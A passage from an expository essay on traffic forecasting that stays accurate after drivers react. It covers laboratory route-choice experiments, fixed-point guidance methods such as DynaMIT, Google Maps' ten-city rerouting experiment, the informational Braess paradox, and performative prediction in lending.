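The system's information ranged from good predictions to random numbers. Chen and Mahmassani's estimates imply that, other things being equal, participants complied about 37% more often with good predictions than with random numbers. With current travel times, they complied 34% more often than with random numbers, so predictions added little trust. Being stuck in a jam just before a choice cut compliance by nearly half. Participants also complied about 14% more often if the system showed them the fastest route after each trip, rather than only their own result, which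 suggests that a forecaster can gain some trust by letting people check its advice.

In one version of Helbing and colleagues' game, the computer advised just enough players to change roads and advised the rest to stay. Players followed about 92% of the recommendations to stay, but they were more willing to move when earlier recommendations had been reliable. When fewer players moved, the recommendations became less reliable, which gave players less reason to follow the next ones. Players who moved also earned less on average than those who stayed, even though players generally earned more by following a recommendation than by refusing it. When the experimenters charged for recommendations, few players bought them, and the whole group did worse.

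A run of accurate forecasts can also lead to later errors by persuading more drivers to act on the forecasts. When that happens, s rises, and forecasts based on its old value become inaccurate. The forecaster therefore has to keep measuring how drivers respond, even if past forecasts have been accurate.

### From small groups to a city

In a laboratory, researchers can change one message and watch the same people respond, which is very hard to do on a real road. Laboratory groups are less useful for predicting how much traffic would swing between roads in a city. If each Bonn student had picked a road independently at random, with a 32% chance of the side road, the standard deviation of the number on the side road would have been 1.98, higher than in any session. The fluctuations were therefore no larger than chance alone could produce in so small a group, although Selten and colleagues reject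 random choice as an account of the students' behaviour, partly because it implies 72% more road changes than they saw.

Chance matters far less among thousands of drivers. In 1,000 separate Bonn groups combined, or 18,000 drivers, the number on the side roads would have a standard deviation of about 54. That is 0.3% of the traffic, compared with about 9% in a single group of 18. A city would see large swings only if many drivers reacted in the same way to the same message, and we cannot tell from the Bonn results how strongly they would.

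The laboratory findings on learning are also hard to apply to real commuters. In the nine-player games, calm periods grew longer with practice, but in one long run this became visible only after about 800 rounds, roughly the number of weekday mornings in three years. Helbing and colleagues expect larger groups to take even longer. The students were paid only for speed, while real commuters care about other things too, such as taking a familiar road or stopping at a school. An experiment that Bittihn and Schadschneider review partly answers the objection that making hundreds of choices in an afternoon is nothing like commuting. Its participants chose a route once a day through the messaging app WeChat and still reached equilibrium.

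Studying drivers before launching a traffic report service may not show how they will respond to it. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) reanalyses a laboratory experiment in which people chose routes both with and without reports during the trip. A model of drivers who learn from one day to the next explained most of the variation when there were no reports, but it did not fit the choices people made with them. According to the paper, the likely explanation is that the reports changed how people decided, so that they were also learning within each trip. If that is right, a forecaster can estimate the response only from people who are already receiving the forecasts.

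## Computing a traffic forecast that stays true after drivers react

In the two-road example, a forecaster who knows s can find the consistent forecast with one line of algebra. No such formula exists for a city, which has hundreds or thousands of road links, travel times that change from minute to minute, and drivers who can change routes mid-trip. The forecaster has to assume a forecast, simulate what drivers would do on hearing it, and compare the resulting travel times with the assumed ones. If they differ, the forecaster needs a good way to choose the next forecast.

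### When prediction is worth the trouble

Bottom calls guidance reactive if it reflects current conditions, and anticipatory if it reflects a forecast of the conditions drivers will meet later in the trip. Kaysi (1992), in *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, had already set out three principles for anticipatory guidance. Operators should base the guidance on projected traffic, the projection should account for how drivers respond to the guidance, and the guidance should agree with the traffic the model then predicts.

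ALI-SCOUT, a route guidance system of the 1980s, forecast travel times without accounting for drivers' reactions to its messages. It extrapolated current travel times along typical curves for the time of day. Ignoring these reactions does little harm while few drivers receive the messages, but the error grows as more drivers receive them.

Anticipatory guidance takes more computing than reactive guidance, and errors in the model can make it less effective. On some networks it performs no better. Bottom describes simulations by Pavlis and Papageorgiou (1999) of two parallel main routes with many links between them. Guidance based only on current travel times produced essentially the same traffic as guidance based on the times drivers would actually experience, because drivers had frequent chances to correct a bad choice. Prediction matters more where trips are long, conditions change quickly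 and exits are far apart.

### Three maps in a loop

Bottom breaks the response function into three parts, each of which the forecaster can model separately:

- The routing map, D, gives the share of drivers who take each route after receiving a set of messages.
- The network loading map, S, gives the traffic conditions that follow from those shares, such as the travel time on each link.
- The guidance map, G, gives the messages that the operator sends under those conditions.

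All three cover a stretch of time, so a "message" here means the whole sequence of messages at every sign or receiver over, say, the next hour. If the forecaster assumes messages m and applies the maps in turn, the result is the messages that the operator would want to send once drivers had reacted. The guidance is consistent if these are the same ones:

G(S(D(m))) = m.

In the two-road example, m is the forecast gap d. The routing map moves sd drivers from A to B, the loading map gives the two travel times, and the guidance map subtracts one from the other. The response function R is these three maps applied in sequence.

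The forecaster can also start the loop from assumed travel times or assumed route shares. A fixed point in one version gives a fixed point in the other two, but the search may take longer in some than in others. In one of Bottom's easier simulated tests, a search over route shares converged within a few dozen rounds, while a search over link travel times needed about 150.

This framework only requires drivers to be predictable. Guidance can be consistent even if some drivers do the opposite of what a sign advises, provided the routing map includes their behavior. The guidance map can cause more difficulty. If a sign has only a few possible messages, the response changes in jumps, so the usual proof that a consistent forecast exists no longer applies. Bottom's practical approach is to search for a consistent forecast as if one existed, and to watch for evidence that it doesn't, such as predicted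 traffic that flips back and forth between routes.

A fixed point of simulated maps is correct inside the simulation but may still be wrong on the road. Engelson called a forecast "self-fulfilling" if it comes true on the road and, in a term Bottom quotes, "recursive" if the forecaster's own models of drivers and roads return it unchanged. In the two-road example, a forecaster who uses an s of 20 when the true value is 40 computes a gap that is recursive but not self-fulfilling. Bottom's "consistent" also describes agreement with the model, so it matches the meaning used in the two-road example only if the model is right.

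### A sign that only half the drivers pass

Many earlier forecasting models assumed that every driver was fully informed about every route before setting out. Bottom gives a small example of what can go wrong when an operator uses one of these models to run a road sign.

In each time period, 100 vehicles leave the same origin for the same destination. They can take path 3 or a shared road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. An electronic sign stands at the fork, so only drivers on the shared road see it. An incident then cuts the capacity of one link on path 1 from 40 vehicles per period to 10.

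| Vehicles per period | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Incident, if every driver knew of it at the start | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Incident, sign set as if every driver knew | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Incident, sign set for the drivers who really pass it | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The fully informed model predicts that 60 drivers will choose path 3 at the start, leaving 40 to reach the sign. To send only 10 of those 40 onto the link with the incident, the operator directs 75% of them to path 2 by varying how long the sign shows each recommendation. But drivers at the origin have not heard about the incident, so 50 of them take the shared road to the sign, as usual. The 25% who are not directed to path 2 then amount to about 13 vehicles, and the link can pass only 10.

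The small surplus adds to the queue every period until the queue reaches back past the fork and blocks path 2 as well. All the traffic then turns to path 3, which can carry only 80 of the 100 vehicles, and the network gridlocks. If the operator instead models who sees the sign, they should direct 80% of the 50 drivers to path 2. The resulting flows of 10, 40 and 50 can continue indefinitely.

The faulty guidance was consistent within its own model, so more computation would not have revealed the mistake. A real operator would probably notice the growing queue and change the sign before the network gridlocked, which is a reason to combine prediction with feedback from sensors. The more realistic model is not necessarily slower to solve. In Bottom's later tests, computing guidance for partly informed drivers did not take noticeably more rounds than computing it for fully informed drivers.

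### Searching for the fixed point

When there are only a few possible messages, a forecaster can try them all. Bottom reports that Kaysi did this, and that de Waal and colleagues (1999) did a similar search on a model of Amsterdam's ring road. They had four signs, each with two possible messages. If every sign kept its message for half an hour, there were 16 combinations, and simulating them took about 100 seconds. If the signs could change every ten minutes, there would be 4,096 combinations, and the computer would need about eight hours to plan 30 minutes of traffic.

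Another method, which takes less computation, is to feed each outcome back in as the next forecast. This plain iteration is the same calculation as publishing the previous morning's gap, but it runs inside a computer, so the bad guesses don't harm any drivers. It fails under the same conditions, for example when s = 40.

Plain iteration is even less reliable when the system gives everyone the same advice. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 drivers follow an app that sends them all to the road it forecasts to be faster, while the other 500 split evenly. With the incident on A, if the app sends its users to B, B takes 22.5 minutes and A takes 21. The next round therefore sends them all to A, which then takes 31 minutes while B takes 17.5, and the round after that sends them back to B. Neither forecast can come true, because the recommended road always becomes the slower one. Both roads would take 22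 minutes if the app sent 50 users to A and 450 to B, but then it would have to give different advice to drivers making the same trip.

SAVaNT, a University of Michigan system first described in 1991, had this problem on a larger scale. It alternated between simulating traffic to get travel times and finding the fastest route for each guided driver. Guided drivers at the same place and time with the same destination received the same route. Since the number of possible route plans was finite, the process had to settle on one plan or repeat a cycle of them.

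Wunderlich, Kaufman and Smith explain in *Link Travel Time Prediction for Decentralized Route Guidance Architectures* that SAVaNT settled only because of a timing error. The simulator recorded a car's travel time when the car left a link, but the route planner treated it as the time for a car just entering. When they corrected the error, the system always cycled. The error had weakened the feedback between rounds by delaying the effect of each route change on the reported travel times.

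They then corrected only a fraction δ of the error, where 0 is the original system and 1 is accurate timing. They tested this on a model of two parallel main roads in Troy, Michigan, with more than 2,500 vehicles entering over 30 minutes. With half the drivers guided, the system settled for δ up to 0.7, though it took 36 rounds instead of 14. The table gives the average trip time for all drivers in minutes.

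| Share of drivers guided | Guidance from current times | SAVaNT with the error | SAVaNT with the best δ | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.36 | 15.28 | 14.95 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 11.71 | 12.48 | 11.28 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 11.11 | 11.72 | 10.30 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 11.27 | cycled | 10.33 | −0.20 |
| 100% | 11.70 | 11.91 | 11.58 | 0.05 |

The original SAVaNT forecasts were mostly worse than using current travel times with no forecast. At every tested share of guided drivers above 10%, they either cycled or led to longer average trips. With the partial correction, SAVaNT gave shorter average trips than current times at every tested share. When 80% of drivers were guided, this required a negative δ, which made the timing less accurate than in the original system, but trips were still about 8% shorter than with current times.

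The partial correction does not produce a true forecast, though. Wunderlich and colleagues prove that the system must settle if δ is low enough, but their proof works by moving every delay report past the end of the forecast period. The planner then treats the roads as empty in every round and produces the same routes each time. Bottom objects that even with less extreme values of δ, the system settles on a solution to a different problem, because drivers would experience travel times that differ systematically from the forecast.

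### Averaging the forecasts

A gentler search moves the forecast only part of the way towards the outcome it would produce:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast).

With s = 40 and α = ½, the forecaster averages the old forecast with the resulting gap. The forecasts run 6, 2.4, 2.76, 2.72. Each step multiplies the distance from the consistent forecast by 1 − α(1 − k), or −0.1, so the distance shrinks to a tenth of its previous size. Plain iteration multiplies it by the slope k, or −1.2. A weight of one half works on these roads for any s below 100. A stronger response requires a smaller α.

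For roadworks that last weeks, a forecaster could apply this rule to real traffic without a model of drivers, by publishing the average of yesterday's message and yesterday's gap. Retraining a machine-learning model on data that its predictions have shaped is a similar iteration. But an accident may last an hour and never recur in the same form. Engelson made this point against theories in which drivers learn from experience what a message really implies. For accidents, the forecaster has to learn in advance, using simulation.

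The method of successive averages, which transport engineers have long used for related problems, lowers α as the search goes on, from ½ to ⅓ to ¼ and so on. On the two roads it gives 6, 2.40, 2.64, 2.69, 2.71, which is slower than a fixed ½, but it can cope with noise. If each simulation run contains some randomness, a fixed α keeps passing that randomness into the forecast, while shrinking weights let it average out. The weights must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the search could stall before it reached the answer, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

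The method of successive averages tends to make quick progress at first and then slow down, partly because poor early guesses continue to influence the result. Bottom tried a remedy from the mathematician Boris Polyak, in which the search takes larger steps and the forecaster uses the average of the forecasts the search has visited. The larger steps make the search explore more and wander more. The averaging adds almost no computing time, because nearly all the computing goes into simulating traffic.

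In simulations of a 15-link network, Polyak averaging was two to four times faster than successive averages when randomness was low or moderate. When one link was cut to a quarter of its capacity, Polyak averaging had less than half as much inconsistency after about 75 rounds as successive averages had after 300. When randomness was high, Bottom found no clear winner. The tests show that both methods can work on a small network, but neither has been proven to work in general for traffic models of this kind.

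### Forecasting against the clock

Traffic keeps changing while the computer runs, so an operator cannot search indefinitely and usually relies on a rolling horizon. In Bottom's illustration, the system estimates the state of the roads every 15 minutes and computes consistent guidance for the next hour, with messages that can change each minute. Drivers receive only the first 15 minutes of these messages before the system starts again with new sensor readings. The system has to compute further ahead than it publishes because a driver who sets out now may meet traffic that forms later.

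More rounds of searching make the guidance more consistent, but they also delay it. The two-road example suggests that the first few rounds remove most of the error. A forecast of 6 minutes differs from the gap it produces by 7.2 minutes. One round of averaging cuts that error to 0.72 minutes, and a second cuts it to 0.07. If each round took several minutes on a real network, the second might not be worth the wait.

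DynaMIT, a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works this way. *Development of a Route Guidance Generation System for Real-Time Application*, by Ben-Akiva, Bierlaire and colleagues, describes its design. The system limits the number of rounds, and if the search has not settled by then, it uses the most consistent forecast it has found. The design also assumes that operators can compute and send messages quickly, since a slow system could make traffic worse.

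An early test simulated a simplified Boston network of eight links, with one of two tunnels at half capacity. Within 20 rounds, DynaMIT found reasonably consistent guidance, which shortened travel times considerably compared with no guidance. But some of the rejected forecasts, including a few that were much less consistent, would have shortened them more, as the false forecast of 6 did in the two-road example.

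Ben-Akiva and colleagues nonetheless kept consistency as the main requirement, because they wanted drivers to find the guidance credible. They suggested using travel time only to choose among several consistent forecasts. This seems a reasonable compromise for a service that drivers use every day, but it still gives the operator some power to steer traffic, because choosing among forecasts that would all come true requires some other goal, such as shorter trips or less pollution.

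Balakrishna, Ben-Akiva and Koutsopoulos, in *Simulation-Based Evaluation of DynaMIT's Route Guidance*, ran a larger test on 211 links of Boston's highway network. A separate and more detailed simulator, MITSIMLab, represented the real city. DynaMIT received only simulated sensor readings and incident details, and sent its forecasts back to the simulated drivers. An incident in one tunnel cut capacity by 65% for 20 minutes during the morning peak. Without guidance, the incident raised the average trip time from 369 seconds to 690.

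Trips became shorter as the share of guided drivers rose to 70%, then slightly longer as it rose from 70% to 100%. Balakrishna and colleagues regard this increase as overreaction. The effect was weaker when DynaMIT updated its guidance every 5 minutes instead of every 10, which suggests that much of it came from guidance going out of date between updates. Updating every 2 minutes seemed to improve the results too little to justify the extra computing.

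They also gave DynaMIT wrong estimates of how many people were travelling. Overestimates and underestimates both lengthened trips, but underestimates lengthened them more. They attribute the difference to the more cautious travel time predictions that come from overestimating demand.

The test is fairer than checking DynaMIT against its own predictions, because the two simulators model traffic differently. It probably still overstates DynaMIT's benefit, because unguided drivers in the test kept to their habitual routes, whereas some real drivers would hear about the incident on the radio or see the queue and turn off. The experiments also did not test what happens when the forecaster's model of how drivers respond to guidance is wrong.

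### Random traffic and mistaken models

When traffic is highly random, even a good model may not yield a useful single forecast. In Bottom's most random simulations, each driver picked a route by chance, with probabilities that depended on the guidance. Repeated runs with the same forecast gave quite different traffic. Bottom therefore redefined consistency for this case to require that the assumed and resulting conditions follow the same probability distribution, even if they don't match in any one run.

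A forecast can meet that standard and still leave the operator without a sensible message to put on a sign. Bottom gives the example of a link that flows freely in half of all runs and is badly congested in the other half. The average is moderate congestion, which never happens. A message based on the latest run would be wrong about half the time.

It is unclear how often real traffic behaves like this. Bottom chose the settings to show a wide range of cases and warns that the most random ones may exaggerate. The scaled-up Bonn groups suggest that individual choices largely cancel out among thousands of drivers, but errors in the estimated number of trips may not. One possible remedy is to let the central computer set targets while local signs adjust their messages to the traffic they measure nearby. Another is to compute rules that tie each message to current conditions, so the operator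 does not have to fix the whole sequence of messages in advance.

A wrong model of drivers is harder to detect than noise. Suppose the forecaster who believes that s is 20 publishes 3.75 and then observes a gap of 1.5. That could happen because s is actually 40, or because s is 20 and the incident added only 3.75 minutes to road A instead of 6. The forecaster can't tell from travel times alone whether the mistake was about the drivers or the road. Counting cars at the fork would help, since 150 drivers leave A if s is 40 and 75 if s is 20, but the forecaster would need to know how many would have taken A that morning without the message.

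There was little evidence from full-scale use when the main methods were being developed. Bottom wrote in 2000 that the choice between reactive and anticipatory guidance was still unsettled, partly because operators lacked experience with full-scale systems of either type. One of the few real trials Bottom describes took place on Scotland's interurban motorways, where drivers have few chances to change route. Messmer and colleagues (1998) measured traffic entering each long stretch, predicted delays further along, and set electronic signs based on those predictions. They first ran the system without displaying its messages, then let it control the signs automatically for a fairly short period. Simulations beforehand had shown significant savings in most incidents, and the public responded favourably to the signs, but neither result shows whether the predicted delays matched the ones drivers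 met.

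## Google Maps steering trips away from congestion in ten US cities

Stronger evidence from real roads came in 2026, when Google reported an experiment with Google Maps in ten US cities. The paper, *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, appeared in *Nature Cities* in June, and Arora and Kreidieh (2026) summarised it for Google in July in *The power of collaboration*. Google changed the routes the app recommended to draw traffic away from busy roads, so the experiment tested steering traffic rather than forecasting it.

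### How Google changed the routes

Google chose the cities because they were congested and had data available to check the results against. In each city, it picked about 100 road segments that were regular bottlenecks or carried dense traffic at peak times.

A navigation app compares routes by adding up the weights of their segments, which depend largely on travel time. Google raised the weights of the chosen segments. The app then recommended another route if one took about as long and used similar types of road, but it still sent drivers through the bottleneck if every alternative was much slower. This changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

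The experiment ran for six months. Google alternated between modified and normal routing from day to day, applying each setting to the whole city.

### Why whole cities alternated

If Google had modified the routes of randomly chosen drivers and compared their trips with everyone else's, as in a drug trial, the comparison would have been misleading because both groups use the same roads.

On the two roads from the earlier example, an incident makes A take 26 minutes and B 20 if drivers hear no message. Suppose a trial moves 100 randomly chosen drivers from A to B, so that A takes 24 minutes and B 21. This saves 800 driver-minutes in total, because the diverted drivers each save 5 minutes, the 400 still on A each save 2, and the 500 who always take B each lose 1. Comparing the diverted drivers with those still on A would give an estimate of only 300 driver-minutes, since the 100 diverted drivers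 are each 3 minutes faster.

One driver's route can affect other drivers' travel times, whereas a drug trial can usually assume that one patient's pill has no effect on another patient. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, points out that this happens even in a simulation. The problem would have been severe if Google had compared individual drivers, because a driver whose new route takes as long as the old one gains nothing, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Google instead compared whole cities on different days, which captures the benefit to those people.

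Alternating the days also spreads bad weather and seasonal changes over both settings. However, it gives drivers little time to notice that a highway has become faster before the normal routing returns. If Google left the modified routing on, more people might start driving on that highway. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes a report from the news site SFGate in which Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that too much success would attract new traffic until the benefit was gone. He said the team kept its changes small for that reason.

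### What happened on the roads

Arora and Kreidieh report these median changes, averaged across cities:

| Measure | Change with modified routing |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate (with the change in speed above) | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | about +0.5% |

On a stretch that normally takes five minutes, a 2% increase in speed saves about six seconds. SFGate reported that travel times fell by 0.7% and that the effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6%.

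The estimates come from a Bayesian model that calculates an effect for each city and hour, partly using data from other cities and hours when there is little for that one. This makes the estimates steadier but also pulls unusual cities towards the average. Arora and Kreidieh call the improvements statistically significant, though they show the uncertainty only in charts, without numerical intervals. They describe the results for all affected segments as more spread out than those for the targeted segments, but still positive.

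The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, trips moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each gaining a little traffic. Arora and Kreidieh say peripheral roads "maintained higher average speeds" even with more vehicles. They may mean higher than on the bottlenecks, in which case some of these roads could still have become slower than on untreated days. The overall rise of 0.35% suggests the gains outweighed any such losses, but an average can't show whether a particular street got worse.

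The environmental benefit is less clear. Arora and Kreidieh estimate potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, while SFGate gives about 1,000 metric tons a year, equal to the emissions of around 200 vehicles.

Google designed the change, ran it on its own app and analysed the results with outside collaborators, including Bayen. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at the University of California, Los Angeles who was not involved, told SFGate that the study illustrated a long-standing idea well. Other researchers would struggle to repeat it without Google's cooperation.

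### Savings for users and savings for everyone

Google had earlier estimated much larger benefits from its app, but only for the people using it. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated a day in December 2020 on 45,000 road segments in Salt Lake City. Vehicles first followed routes based on those that Google users had taken. The researchers then randomly chose as many vehicles as there were navigation requests and gave each the fastest route, based on travel times that the simulation updated every ten minutes. The other vehicles kept their original routes.

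The rerouted vehicles saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Those whose route actually changed saved 12.5% of their travel time and 3.4% of their emissions. These figures leave out the other vehicles, which may have gained or lost time, and the savings across all vehicles can differ greatly from those of the rerouted ones. In the trial with 100 diverted drivers, those drivers save 19% of their travel time, while the total travel time of all 1,000 drivers falls by 3.5%.

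Traffic was light in December 2020 because of the pandemic, and Arora and colleagues expected larger savings once congestion returned. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, found less favourable results when they counted every vehicle's emissions. They simulated morning traffic in three Italian cities, using routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Mapbox and Bing Maps, and raised the share of drivers following an app from 0 to 100%. In light traffic, most of the services reduced emissions. The table shows the results for heavy traffic.

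| City | Fall in the number of road segments used, at full adoption | Emissions per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | Lowest when 70–80% of drivers followed an app |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | Fell 19–22% at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Mapbox and Bing Maps |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; at higher adoption, up to 2.2% above the level without apps for Google Maps and 9.1% for Bing Maps |

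Cornacchia and colleagues attribute this to apps suggesting similar routes for similar requests, which concentrates traffic on the same main roads. In Florence, highways and other major roads accounted for 18% of emissions when nobody used an app and 36% when everybody did. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel consumption into account, followed a similar pattern to the other services.

Two features of the simulation may exaggerate the harm. First, the apps supplied routes for typical traffic, so they could not send drivers around a jam that their own advice had caused. Live routing could relieve some of these jams, although it could also cause the swings that result from late or one-sided information. Second, drivers without an app followed randomly altered versions of the fastest route, which spread them across the network from the start. Real drivers who all know the same main road may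 be less spread out.

Other work suggests that universal use is not ideal. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) simulated drivers with live routing and found that traffic improved when 30–60% of them followed it. According to Planetizen (2018), researchers at the Berkeley institute Bayen directed had found that apps could help an individual driver while worsening congestion overall.

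The ten-city experiment fits these results, because its gains came from sending fewer trips down the busiest roads. But it compared two versions of Google Maps, so it cannot show whether those cities would have more or less congestion without navigation apps.

### When learning of another road makes drivers slower

When some drivers learn of more roads and everyone else's knowledge stays the same, the newly informed drivers can end up with longer trips. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) define this effect in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. Unlike in the original Braess paradox, the roads already exist and only some drivers learn about them.

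One of their examples, rescaled to whole numbers of drivers and minutes, has two roads from home to a midpoint, two from the midpoint to work, and a bypass from home to work.

| Road | Where it runs | Minutes with n drivers |
|---|---|---|
| P | Home to midpoint | n/80 |
| Q | Home to midpoint | 7.5 + n/40 |
| R | Midpoint to work | n/30 |
| S | Midpoint to work | 20 |
| Bypass | Home to work | n/40 |

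A group of 1,300 drivers knows Q, R and the bypass. Another 400 know P, S and the bypass. At first, 300 of the larger group take Q and then R, and the other 1,000 take the bypass. The smaller group takes P and then S. Every trip takes 25 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch.

An app then tells the larger group about P, which takes 5 minutes while Q takes 15. Drivers abandon Q for P, and others leave the bypass to join them. P slows down, so the 400 drivers who used it before move to the bypass. Traffic settles with 600 of the larger group on P and R, and the other 700 sharing the bypass with the 400. Every trip now takes 27.5 minutes. Going back to Q would not save time, because R is now so crowded that Q and R together also take 27.5 minutes.

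Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen on a network made up of one or more sections in a row, provided every route through a section includes a road that no other route through that section uses. Simple parallel roads meet this condition, so it cannot happen in the two-road example. For any other network with a single origin and destination, they prove that some combination of travel-time formulas produces the paradox. Few real networks meet the condition, so the paradox is hard to rule out, but the theorem does not establish how often real roads have travel times that produce it. They also prove that the worst-case inefficiency is no greater when drivers know different roads than when everyone knows every road.

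### What an accurate forecast costs

The app in the paradox gave its users no false information, yet they would have been better off without it. By contrast, the false forecast of 6 in the two-road example shortens the average trip slightly more than the consistent forecast of 2.73 does. The table gives total travel time in driver-minutes for four messages about the incident on A. The middle two columns assume that s is 40, as the forecaster believes, and the others give the totals if s is really 20 or 80.

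| Announced gap (min) | Actual gap, s = 40 (min) | Total, s = 40 | Total, s = 20 | Total, s = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.00 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| 2.73 | 2.73 | 22,157 | 22,489 | 22,028 |
| 4.58 | 0.50 | 21,992 | 22,244 | 23,000 |
| 6 | −1.20 | 22,088 | 22,112 | 24,632 |

With s = 40, the lowest possible total requires the forecaster to announce 4.58 minutes when the real gap will be half a minute.

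But announcing 4.58 instead of 2.73 saves only 165 driver-minutes, or about 10 seconds per driver. The consistent forecast already saves 843 of the 1,008 driver-minutes that the best message could save. Compared with the consistent forecast, the exaggeration saves about a minute and a half for each of the 317 drivers who stay on A and two minutes for each of the 74 extra drivers who switch to B, but the other 609 drivers on B each lose about 45 seconds.

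The exaggerated message is also riskier if drivers are more responsive than the forecaster thinks. If s is really 80, announcing 4.58 sends so many drivers to B that the total is as high as with no message, while announcing 2.73 still saves nearly 1,000 driver-minutes. If s is 20, announcing 4.58 works better than announcing 2.73, because both messages move too few drivers and 4.58 moves more of them.

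Regular commuters would probably notice that announced gaps of 4.58 minutes keep turning out to be only 0.5 minutes. If they learn to treat 4.58 as 0.5, only 20 drivers leave A, and the total rises to 22,792, well above the total under an accurate forecast. If they scale down every announcement in the same way, the forecaster would have to announce a gap of 42 minutes to get 183 drivers to leave A again.

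*À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google Maps mistakenly showed Scotland's A9, a main road, as closed. The app sent drivers onto a single-track country road instead, and the traffic left residents of three villages unable to get out.

### Recommending a road instead of misreporting a time

A route recommendation can shorten trips without the app announcing a false travel time. In the two-road example with s = 40, suppose the app announces a gap of 0.5 minutes, which moves 20 drivers by itself, and also advises another 163 of A's drivers to take B. If they comply, 183 drivers switch, the gap is 0.5 minutes as announced, and total travel time is at its minimum. Because the recommendation can move some drivers separately, the public number doesn't have to both forecast the gap and move all of them.

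The app stops at 183 because it accounts for the delay each driver causes for others. If it sent 200 drivers to B, both roads would take 22 minutes and nobody could gain by switching, but the total would be 22,000 minutes, slightly above the minimum. One more driver on A would then delay the 300 people there by a combined 6 minutes, while one more on B would delay the 700 there by 7. To minimise the total, the app therefore keeps 17 more drivers on A, although A is then half a minute slower than B.

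A route's marginal cost is the driver's own travel time plus the delay the driver causes others. Sending each driver along the route with the lowest marginal cost minimises total travel time, if the app can estimate these costs correctly. The project description for the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* applies the idea to emissions. It warns that minimising each driver's own emissions could raise the total, because the resulting congestion makes other vehicles emit more. Google's extra cost on bottlenecks is a rough version of marginal-cost routing. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, by Çolak, Lima and González, found that a central routing system needs to give only moderate weight to the common good to save significant travel time overall. This may help explain why changing under 2% of trips had a measurable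 effect.

A recommendation can still mislead, because someone who asks an app for a route will probably assume that it is the best one for them. They may object to taking a slower road to benefit strangers. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or city authorities about the experiment. Arora and Kreidieh describe a change to how the app chose routes and mention no change to the displayed travel times. If those times were accurate, drivers could see how long the recommended trip would take, but not that Google had chosen it partly to relieve another road.

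One remedy is to publish the rule behind the messages. *Inferring the prior in routing games using public signalling* (Verbree and Cherukuri, 2021) studies a traffic service that commits to such a rule in advance. Suppose A has an incident on half of all mornings, and the service warns drivers on all of those mornings and on one in five of the others. A driver who knows the rule can work out that a warning means an incident five times in six. The service can still influence traffic by choosing how much to reveal, but drivers know how far to trust each message. The best rule depends on how common drivers believed incidents were beforehand, and the paper shows that misjudging those beliefs can increase total travel time.

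A navigation app inevitably influences traffic, since even sending each user along their own fastest route affects other drivers and residents. Using recommendations to steer drivers therefore seems defensible if the provider discloses its aim and shows accurate times for the alternatives. Showing deliberately false times seems much harder to defend, because on the two roads it saves about 10 seconds per driver and stops working once drivers realize the times are false.

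Disclosure matters more when a provider is large and can change what its users do, an ability that machine-learning researchers call performative power. The same method that reduces congestion on a highway could keep traffic off a street near a school, or send more customers past a business that pays the provider. Although drivers can check a predicted travel time against a clock, they can't tell from a recommended route which of these aims it serves.

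## Retraining a model on data its own predictions have shaped

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the general problem that deploying a machine learning model can change the data it has to predict. Companies usually respond by retraining, which means repeatedly collecting new data, fitting the model again and deploying it. Publishing the previous morning's gap on the two roads is a simple version of this procedure.

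Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add 0.4 points to the share who default:

actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate.

The bank first trains its model on old loans made at the lowest interest rate, so the model predicts that 6% of borrowers will default. The bank then charges more interest, and 8.4% default. The retrained model predicts 8.4%, so the bank raises the rate again, and 9.36% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 10%, which is the consistent forecast. That forecast is also self-fulfilling, since four in ten of the defaults it predicts would not have happened at the lowest rate.

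### Stable and optimal models

A real lending model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, based on features such as income, and applicants may change those features to get a better score. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider this harder to fix than the effect of the interest rate. The bank could include the rate in the model, but applicants who rearrange their finances to look creditworthy weaken the patterns the model learned from past customers.

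The distribution map describes both effects. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of features and outcomes that follows when the bank uses that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point Z, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces:

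PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ\*, only has to be the best one for the data it produces:

θ\* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ\*).

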